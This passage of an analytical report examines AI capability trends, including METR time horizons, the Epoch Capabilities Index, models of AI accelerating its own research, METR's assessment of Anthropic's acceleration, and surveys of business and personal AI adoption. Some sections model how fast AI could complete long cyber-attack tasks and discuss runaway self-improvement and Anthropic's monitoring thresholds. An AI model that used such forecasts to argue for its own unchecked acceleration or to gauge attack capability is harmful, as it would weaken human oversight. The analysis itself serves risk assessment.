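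The three measures that sped up mainly cover programming and mathematics, where developers have worked hardest and a computer can check the answers. METR's results on judgement suggest that the speed-up really is limited to such areas. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so Epoch AI's comparison can show whether progress has accelerated but gives little evidence about whether it will level off.

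### Linear, exponential and logistic at once

The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two estimates average about 15 points a year.

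This chart appears to show steady progress and METR's appears to show an explosion, but both probably reflect the same trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months and grows about eightfold a year.

The conversion is approximate. At five points per doubling, a gain of 14 points a year means a doubling time of 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means 3.7 months. With a gain of 15 points a year, the doubling time would be 3.2 months if a doubling took four points and 4.8 months if it took six. Ho and colleagues provide some independent support for the rule. They linked the progress of the best models to a 7.6-fold yearly rise in the time horizon, which is a doubling every 4.1 months.

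Whether the line is still straight depends on which models are on the chart. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. When Anthropic's internal models are included, the company's progress on the index since October 2025 is about 1.9 times as fast as before. If that pace held and the conversion still applied, the doubling time would be close to two months. However, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

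The danger of a particular harm depends on whether an AI system can complete the work that the harm requires, and neither scale measures that danger. The table covers a 40-hour task and a system whose 50% horizon starts at 38 minutes, assuming progress of 15 ECI points a year. It again uses METR's success curve with its fivefold gap, though in practice the gap varies from model to model.

| Year | Points gained on the ECI | 50% time horizon | Chance of completing the 40-hour task |
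|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 38 minutes | 3% |
| 1 | 15 | 5 hours | 14% |
| 2 | 30 | 40 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 45 | 320 hours | 86% |
| 4 | 60 | 2,560 hours | 97% |

The same trend gives a straight line in the second column, an exponential in the third and an S-curve in the last. This is because METR's formula makes the chance of success a logistic function of the logarithm of the horizon. If the horizon grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the chance of completing any fixed task follows a logistic curve over time. For the 40-hour task, about three-quarters of the change happens in the two middle years.

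The total hazard from many such tasks can follow yet another curve. Suppose one type of attack takes 5 hours, the next 10, the next 20 and so on. If the horizon doubles every four months, about three more types come within reach each year, so the number of types grows linearly. But if each type does twice as much damage as the last, the damage within reach doubles every four months. Choosing between these cases would require a list of harmful tasks with their lengths and likely damage, which neither METR nor Epoch AI claims to provide.

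METR's tests also differ from real attacks. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's researchers concede their tasks involve no other agents, seldom limit resources and rarely punish mistakes. An attacker in a defended computer network faces all three difficulties, because the defender reacts and one careless step can raise the alarm. A 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks may correspond to a much shorter one in such a network.

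Witkin goes further and argues that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will transform work or endanger society. One of his reasons is that METR took its human times from a small, biased sample of its peers. This is a good objection to the horizon's level but a weaker one to its growth. If everyone METR timed was twice as slow as a typical expert, every horizon would be double its true length, but the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would change only if the bias grew with the length of the task, which is possible now that most of the longest times are estimates.

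METR's tasks cover cybersecurity more directly than any other hazardous field, but its headline trend combines cybersecurity tasks with software engineering and machine learning tasks. In separate work on other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An assessor can therefore use the doubling time as a first guess for a dangerous skill, but has to measure the starting horizon for that skill directly.

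### What the next two years could show

For checkable tasks in software and mathematics, growth by a fixed number of hours a year now fits the data badly, as does an S-curve that levels off at a few hours. METR also found that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. A single seven-month doubling time no longer describes the whole period since 2019 well, because the later models are consistently above that trend.

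Three kinds of curve remain possible. The doubling time may stay near its present value, it may keep shrinking, or the horizon may be on the early part of an S-curve with a high ceiling. The table starts each curve at 40 hours in September 2026 and adds a return to the old trend for comparison. In the third row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the fourth, the ceiling is 4,000 hours, about two years of work for one person.

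| Future course | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months again | 72 h | 131 h | 431 h |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 127 h | 403 h | 4,060 h |
| Each doubling 10% quicker | 133 h | 576 h | 55,000 h |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 4,000 hours | 124 h | 370 h | 2,030 h |

A return to the old trend could become visible within a year. The other three curves differ by about 7% after six months, a gap far too small for METR to measure. After a year, the fastest-growing curve is only about one and a half times as high as the slowest, a smaller gap than that between GPT-5's first two official values. The three curves become clearly different only in the second year, and by then the S-curve is past its midpoint.

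Horizons of that length will be slow to measure, because a professional needs ten working weeks to finish a 400-hour task. In that time, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by more than half.

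## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Time horizons of several hundred hours take months to measure, so horizon measurements alone will not soon show whether progress is exponential or faster. Another approach is to look at what would cause a further speed-up. If better AI continues to speed up AI research by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of that research, the doubling time will keep shrinking. If AI gives researchers only a fixed boost, the doubling time will shorten once and growth will remain exponential.

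### Feedback against difficulty

Let $A$ be a measure of capability for which doubling makes sense, such as the time horizon, and let $g$ be its growth rate. A simple equation for the pace of progress is

$$g = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{f-d}$$

$R$ is the inputs that money buys, mainly computing power and staff, and $\lambda$ sets how much they help. The feedback $f$ is how strongly a more capable AI speeds up research, and the difficulty $d$ is how quickly further gains get harder. The constant $c$ only sets the units. If $f$ is 0.5, quadrupling capability doubles the speed of research. If $d$ is also 0.5, quadrupling capability makes the next doubling twice as hard, so the two effects cancel.

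The table holds the inputs constant and starts from a doubling time of four months.

| $f - d$ | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 months | 1 month | 5 days | Hyperbolic, infinite after about 14 months |
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | Exponential |
| −0.5 | 4 months | 16 months | 7.5 years | Slower than exponential |

In practice the inputs have been growing fast. If $R$ grows at the rate $r$, the growth rate of $g$ itself is

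$$\frac{\dot g}{g} = \lambda r + (f-d)\,g$$

Progress accelerates whenever this sum is positive, which can happen even if $f$ is smaller than $d$. In that case the pace eventually settles at $g = \lambda r/(d-f)$. Suppose that inputs quadruple every year, that $\lambda$ is 0.5 and that difficulty $d$ exceeds feedback $f$ by 0.5. Capability then also quadruples every year, so it doubles every six months. If AI becomes more useful in research and the difference falls to 0.25, capability eventually doubles every three months.

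AI would then have doubled the pace of progress, but progress would still slow down if the inputs stopped growing. The feedback sustains itself only if $f$ exceeds $d$, in which case progress would keep accelerating even if nobody bought another chip. Showing that AI has sped up AI research is therefore not enough to establish superexponential growth.

### Fifteen months, then three

An economist's model of a "takeoff" shows how lopsided such growth can be. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability $F$ on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his equation,

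$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

$K$ is a company's computing power, $x$ is the share it spends on capability research, and $\phi$ is the productivity of that research, which combines the effects of feedback and difficulty. Gan assumes that productivity rises tenfold along the scale and that computing power doubles every six months. When $\varepsilon$ is one half, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace.

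In Gan's model, the takeoff lasts 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the scale and about three on the second. These figures are assumptions or follow from assumptions, and none was measured. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and calls his calibration illustrative. The halfway point also depends on how he spaced the scale.

His equation can still show where the acceleration comes from. The lower rows of the table use his starting pace but leave out one or both sources of acceleration.

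| What speeds up research | First half of the scale | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI and growing computing power | 15 months | 3 months |
| Better AI only | 24 months | 8 months |
| Growing computing power only | 21 months | 9 months |
| Neither | 40 months | 40 months |

Even in a model built around AI that improves AI, the growing stock of chips contributes about as much as the feedback does. Gan also places three-quarters of the cumulative danger in the second half of the scale. A company that reviews its risks every three months might review them only once in that time.

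### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is actually speeding up its own development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with the company's internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

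Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR did receive the models' test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. METR could place them on the same timeline as public models by using the date when most Anthropic employees gained access.

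In the main public measurement, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A straight line on this kind of index corresponds roughly to exponential growth in the time horizon, so a steeper line means that the growth rate itself, $g$, has increased.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement is that the pace has doubled, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3-fold or as high as threefold. That judgement also draws on evidence METR could not publish, and most, but not all, of the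 team agreed with it.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates from the same scores that the lasting pace of progress is 1.4 times the old one. According to 80,000 Hours, he points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. For example, if scores used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 in the past year, but 5 of those points came from the jump, the lasting pace would be 14 points a year. The newest unreleased models are some evidence against his view, because scores kept climbing quickly after the jump. Including them raised the estimated pace from 1.7 times the old one, in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9, according to Infobae.

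METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic was catching up. If Anthropic had been gaining 10 points a year while its rivals gained 14, a year of 19 points would be 1.9 times its own past pace but only about 1.4 times theirs. METR says an unusually slow stretch between 2023 and 2025 may have led it to overestimate the acceleration. Its other explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks, so the earlier models' scores understated what they could do.

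Catching up is easier than leading because a follower can copy the leader. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from copying, but this source of progress ends once it catches up. If Anthropic maintains its faster pace while in the lead, catching up will become a poor explanation for that pace.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as an explanation for the acceleration. It also considered hiring, a new supply of data and a major research breakthrough. According to 80,000 Hours, these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

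From this guess, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive a pace 1.7 times the historical one because of AI. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

The remaining fifth of the increase, 0.18, comes from other causes.

Little published evidence supports the 80% figure. 80,000 Hours cites the timing, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. This is weak evidence, because METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The interviews are more informative about how AI helps. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they try many more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how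 much of it was due to AI.

In informal Slack polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

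Even if the answers are accurate, they could be consistent with a doubling of overall pace. Suppose AI makes 55% of the research process twelve times faster and leaves the rest, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. A process that took 100 days then takes about 50, because 55 days shrink to fewer than five and the other 45 remain. Even if the faster part took no time at all, the process would still take 45 days. To shorten it further, AI would have to speed up the other 45% of the work.

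### The computers behind the researchers

According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. But in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes much of the speed-up to R&D compute and less than half to AI.

His argument concerns the computing power used for experiments, which is separate from the training computation METR ruled out. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more computers to run the tests. He uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk:

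$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

$L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is computing power for research. If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46. If the company also doubles its computing power for research, progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and computing power for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% attributes 44% to AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion.

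The equation can also be used to check the staff polls. AI labour alone would have to make the research workforce about 2.7 times as productive to raise the pace 1.7-fold. A true twelvefold gain in productivity would raise the pace 3.9-fold, above the upper end of METR's range.

Whether the additional computers count as a separate cause depends partly on definition, since the company may have bought them because AI made them worth having. But the distinction matters a great deal for predicting the next few years, because chips and electricity have to be paid for and delivered, whereas AI labour can be copied. If half the speed-up comes from running more experiments on more machines, that half will fade when the supply of machines grows more slowly. Tadepalli therefore thinks his result favours rules that restrict computing power for research.

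His equation may even overstate AI's contribution. It allows extra labour to make up for scarce computers without limit, though he writes that researchers without computers can't find out which of their ideas work. If labour and computers substitute for each other as poorly as code and human review do in the study by Demirer and colleagues, adding AI labour alone would soon stop helping.

The table combines several estimates of Anthropic's pace with METR's 80% and with a share of one half, just above Tadepalli's.

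| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Pace due to AI, if its share is 80% | Pace due to AI, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low case) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 (Ord's reading) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (METR's index estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 (METR's high case) | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If Ord is right about the pace and Tadepalli about AI's share, Greenblatt's forecast was roughly accurate. But Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong, and that METR's report made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely.

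### Trusting evidence that nobody can see

Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report, saying it wanted to keep that evidence from helping other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

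This affects the objections as well as the finding. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part left unredacted. He may well be right, but readers can't give much weight to arguments that no outsider can examine. One reason to trust METR's judgement is that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But a sceptic might have read some of the redacted evidence differently, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

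### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its research. By then, it plans to have specific protections against theft of its models and to be closely monitoring its internal AI development. In its August 2026 public risk report, the company said the speed-up from AI was large but less than twofold.

A confidential version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".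 In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5.

Anthropic's denial and METR's finding can both be true, because the pace could double without AI causing all of the increase. METR's central estimates are that the overall pace is close to twice what it was, and that AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times its earlier level for AI alone to account for a doubling. That is higher than METR's best estimate but well within its range.

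In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since changed its position. According to 80,000 Hours, the company states in its latest filing for a share offering that it has crossed the threshold, judging by the present pace and what it expects of its next models.

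### A forecasting model that was wrong

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Its *AI 2027* scenario had AI gradually speeding up research, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of that schedule. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4%. They say the model was wrong, and they reached no strong conclusion about why in a preliminary search.

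They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They use several methods to estimate when this will happen.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste" (its judgement about what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
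| Exponential growth in staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Rising gains in research speed per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software progress can accelerate on its own | Some time in 2027 |
| Old forecasting model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

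The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on data from one company and some use the same staff reports that METR considers weak. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may be too optimistic. They also note that several of the methods ignore the further speed-up that automation would bring, an omission that would make the dates too late.

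The earliest predicted date comes from the model they have just said is wrong. The date moves later when they also require that model's runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. A typical run chosen only because it matched the November figure was still below 1.2 in May, so its speed-up was growing faster than in the runs that match both figures.

Filtering on METR's estimate as if it were exact ignores its uncertainty. Suppose METR would report a result this large eight times in ten if the speed-up were real, and one time in ten if it were smaller. Someone who fully trusted the old model's 4% would then raise it to 25%. Lifland and colleagues changed their view much more than that, which makes sense only if they have largely stopped trusting the old model. That is a reasonable reaction to a surprise, but they have no tested model to replace it.

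The evidence is weakest for research taste, the skill being extrapolated. On METR's tests of work that requires a lot of judgement, AI still falls well short of good human researchers. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but people still choose most of the research directions. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers but shows early signs that it will soon contribute more on its own.

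### What could stop the feedback

80,000 Hours describes what would happen if AI progress kept speeding up, with each speed-up bringing the next one sooner. Two years of progress would take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Progress would follow a hyperbola, which requires $f$ to stay above $d$ at every step.

Genewein and colleagues accept that self-improvement could produce hyperbolic growth, but they cite the philosopher David Thorstad for the view that *sustained* hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. In finite systems, they write, frictions usually slow growth long before the curve reaches infinity, turning it into an S-curve. They don't know when frictions would set in for AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

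AI capability could still grow a great deal before an S-curve levels off. With $f-d$ at 0.5 and a first doubling of four months, it would grow 32-fold in just over 11 months. If the feedback then failed completely, the runaway growth would end at a finite level, but a safety team would have had less than a year to prepare for systems 32 times as capable on this measure. Thorstad's point is therefore a strong objection to forecasts of unlimited growth, but a much weaker one to forecasts of a year of dangerously fast growth.

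Nobody has yet observed a leading company's models improving faster and faster while its computing power stays the same. That would be direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development by more than the rising difficulty of further progress is slowing it. As long as companies keep adding computers, it will be hard to separate the effects of better AI from those of more computing power.

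## How fast firms and people are adopting AI

AI reaches most people and decisions because a firm or person has chosen to use it, so the second premise of the compounding argument depends on how fast AI use is spreading. Adoption has to follow some kind of S-curve, but it could still be in the early phase that looks exponential.

### One survey, two questions

The US Census Bureau runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks. It samples about 1.2 million businesses, each of which gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks. In September 2023 the Bureau began asking them whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% that autumn to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). It was 10% in the second survey of October 2025, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500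 Firms* (2026).

In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover AI use "in any of its business functions". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, puts the average of the last four surveys of 2025 at about 18%. The Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) gives 22% for July 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the newest reading as 24.6% for 21 September to 4 October, up from 17.3% in the first survey with the new wording.

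The old wording had confused some firms that used AI for hiring or accounting. They answered no because they didn't think of that as producing anything, according to Bureau documents quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. But the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the wording was deliberately narrow, to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. The new series therefore counts these simple uses as well as the ones firms had mistakenly left out.

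Joining the two series would make the change of wording look like growth. The combined series would rise from 3.7% to 24.6% in three years, or 87% a year, but neither series grew faster than about 61% a year on its own. No single conversion factor can correct for the new wording either. Allen found that when the wording changed, reported use jumped by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing.

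### Exponential or logistic

If adoption $p$ grows exponentially, $\ln p$ rises by the same amount every year. If it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the constant is the yearly rise in $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the logistic slope. For two readings $t$ years apart, the exponential rate $r$ and the logistic slope $k$ are

$$r = \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{p_2}{p_1}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{t}\left(\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right)$$

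| Series | Readings | Exponential rate | Growth per year | Logistic slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old question | 3.7% (September 2023), 10% (October 2025) | 0.48 | 61% | 0.51 |
| New question, to July | 18% (November 2025), 22% (July 2026) | 0.30 | 35% | 0.38 |
| New question, to autumn | 17.3% (November 2025), 24.6% (late September 2026) | 0.40 | 49% | 0.50 |

In July, the exponential growth rate and the logistic slope were both well below their earlier values, so adoption seemed to have slowed by either measure. With the autumn reading included, the exponential rate is still lower, but the logistic slope is only 0.01 below its earlier value. That difference is too small to distinguish from sampling error, which, with about 20,000 firms answering each survey, makes the newer slope uncertain by at least 0.06 in either direction.

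A steady slope combined with falling percentage growth is typical of a logistic curve, on which the exponential growth rate at adoption level $p$ is $r = k(1-p)$. If $k$ is 0.51, $r$ is 0.48 when adoption is around 6% and 0.40 when it is around 21%, which are the rates in the table. The match is partly luck, because the two questions measure different things, but each series is compatible with an S-curve that is still far from its ceiling.

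The calculation above assumed a ceiling of 100%, but many businesses may never have a use for AI. Two readings can't determine the ceiling, because they give only two equations and a logistic curve has three unknowns (its ceiling, slope and midpoint). Every curve in the next table passes exactly through both readings, 17.3% and 24.6%.

| Assumed ceiling | Slope needed | Adoption in autumn 2028 |
|---|---|---|
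| 30% | 1.37 | 30% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 40% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 47% |
| None (exponential) | – | 55% |

The Census Bureau's intermediate reading for late April 2026 put adoption at 19.8%, below the 21% to 22% given by all four curves. Adoption rose by 2.5 percentage points in the first five and a half months and by 4.8 in the next five, whereas growth would be expected to slow near a ceiling.

Firms had expected less, with about 22% saying in spring that they thought they would be using AI by the autumn. Their forecasts have usually been quite good. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that businesses predicted their AI use six months ahead to within two percentage points on average. Adoption first fell short of their expectations, then exceeded them, and then nearly matched them.

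Some observers took an earlier pause in adoption for a ceiling. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had dropped by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at businesses with over 250 employees. The Census Bureau was changing its survey question at the time, so nobody can tell how long the old series would have stayed flat. On the new question, use at businesses with 250 or more employees had reached 37% by May. In October it averaged 40.7% over six surveys, according to programmer Simon Willison's chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

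### The same pattern in Europe

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, surveys enterprises with at least ten employees. The share using AI was 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). That share grew 67% from 2023 to 2024 and 48% from 2024 to 2025, close to the American figures for the old and new questions. The logistic slope also fell, from 0.57 to 0.47, although the yearly gain rose from 5.4 to 6.5 percentage points.

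No single exponential or logistic curve fits the whole European series, because adoption was nearly flat from 2021 to 2023. Adoption rose quickly after generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, became widely available. A later technology, such as reliable agents, could start another rise, so even a well-measured slowdown might not last.

Adoption also varies widely between countries. In 2025 the share was 42% in Denmark, according to TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), and under 9% in Bulgaria. If both countries were on the same logistic curve with a slope of 0.5, Bulgaria would be about four years behind.

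### Large firms and few functions

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses extra AI questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and early 2026. There were about 117,000 responses, but only about 10% of the businesses contacted replied. If the rest used AI more or less often than those that replied, the estimated level of AI use would be wrong, though estimated growth would be affected less as long as the bias stayed the same.

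They found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when they weighted each firm by its number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that, in the same data, 30% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 17% of those with fewer than 20. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50% to 60%. It was below 10% in construction, transport, agriculture, and accommodation and food services.

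The share of firms using AI can hide large changes in the share of workers exposed to it. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs. If the 59% of them that did not use AI this autumn all adopted it, the share of firms using AI would rise by only half a percentage point, but the share of employees working at a firm that uses AI could rise by as much as 33 points.

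Most firms that used AI used it narrowly, with 57% using it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions in the supplement. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it themselves. Employees in some firms evidently started using AI on their own. A risk manager who counts only the systems the company has bought would miss this use.

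### Why surveys give 18%, 41% and 78%

Other surveys from about the same time produced much higher figures. The table shows the three surveys Allen compares, plus the employment-weighted Census figure.

| Who answered, late 2025 | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | Firms using AI | 18% |
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | Employees at firms using AI | 32% |
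| Workers (Real-Time Population Survey) | Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | Employees at firms using AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the surveys differ mainly because they count different things. Most firms are tiny, so a count of firms mostly reflects tiny firms, while a survey of workers or one weighted by employment mostly reflects large ones. Figures from Bonney and colleagues suggest that this explains less of the difference than Allen thinks. Weighting by employment raises the Census result by 14 points, less than a quarter of the 60-point gap between the surveys of businesses and executives.

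The rest must come from causes that Allen also lists but considers less important. Census respondents may think the question refers to substantial use, while an executive may count a firm as using AI if any employee uses a chatbot. Respondents also differ in how much they know about their firm's use of AI. About one in ten Census respondents did not know whether their firm used it, but counting all of those firms as users would raise the share of firms using AI only to about 29%. Senior managers may also feel pressure to say that their company uses AI.

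NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* found that 69% of firms were using AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. Central banks and a university asked nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. A McKinsey survey from the same period put adoption at 88% of organisations, according to AI News.

Payment records don't depend on what respondents remember, but they have their own bias. Ramp, which sells company cards and spending software, found that 46.6% of businesses in its data paid for AI in December 2025, but its customers may well buy new software earlier than other firms do. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share at more than half for September 2026, about twice the share of firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI at all.

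The Census figure is the best estimate of the share of firms using AI. The workers' survey best estimates the share of workers using it, and the executives' survey best estimates how many people have a colleague or manager who could bring AI into their work. Because the surveys measure different things, a growth rate calculated from one survey's first figure and another's last is useless.

### Adoption by people

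AI adoption is higher among individuals than among firms. Alexander Bick of the St. Louis Fed, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard University survey American adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter. In their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the share using generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The share using it at work rose from 33.3% to 45.2% over the same period, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

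Overall use rose 9.9 percentage points in the first year and 7.2 in the next three quarters. This is linear growth of about ten points a year, as one would expect near the middle of an S-curve. It cannot last long, since four more years at this pace would bring the share above 100%.

The number of people using ChatGPT worldwide has grown faster, from a much smaller share of the population. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. That is three doublings in 23 months, or one every seven to eight months, similar to the doubling time in METR's original time-horizon trend. Three more doublings would bring the total to 6.4 billion, more than three-quarters of humanity. So this exponential growth, too, has at most a few doublings left, and it could end sooner if users switch to rival chatbots.

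### Compared with the PC and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) finds that, overall, people adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted the PC or the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. At work, they adopted it about as fast as the PC.

About 20% of American adults used a PC three years after IBM launched its own in 1981. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, 54.6% used generative AI, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, an update by the same economists. Generative AI would still lead if the start dates were somewhat different. Counting from the home computers of 1977 would make PC adoption look even slower, and counting from the GPT-3 writing tools of 2021 would shorten generative AI's lead by only about a year.

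But the comparison is little help in predicting how much further adoption will go, and part of generative AI's lead is due to cost. A PC in 1981 cost more than a thousand dollars and came without the software most people would want. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices and internet connections that people already had. People could try it in a minute, whereas someone who had bought a PC was committed to using it. Counting only regular users would be fairer, and it would shrink generative AI's lead.

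At work, where employers have to change procedures and train people, generative AI has spread about as fast as the PC did. Its adoption can therefore be called unprecedented in the number of people who have used it, but not in how fast it has spread through workplaces.

### Wide but shallow use

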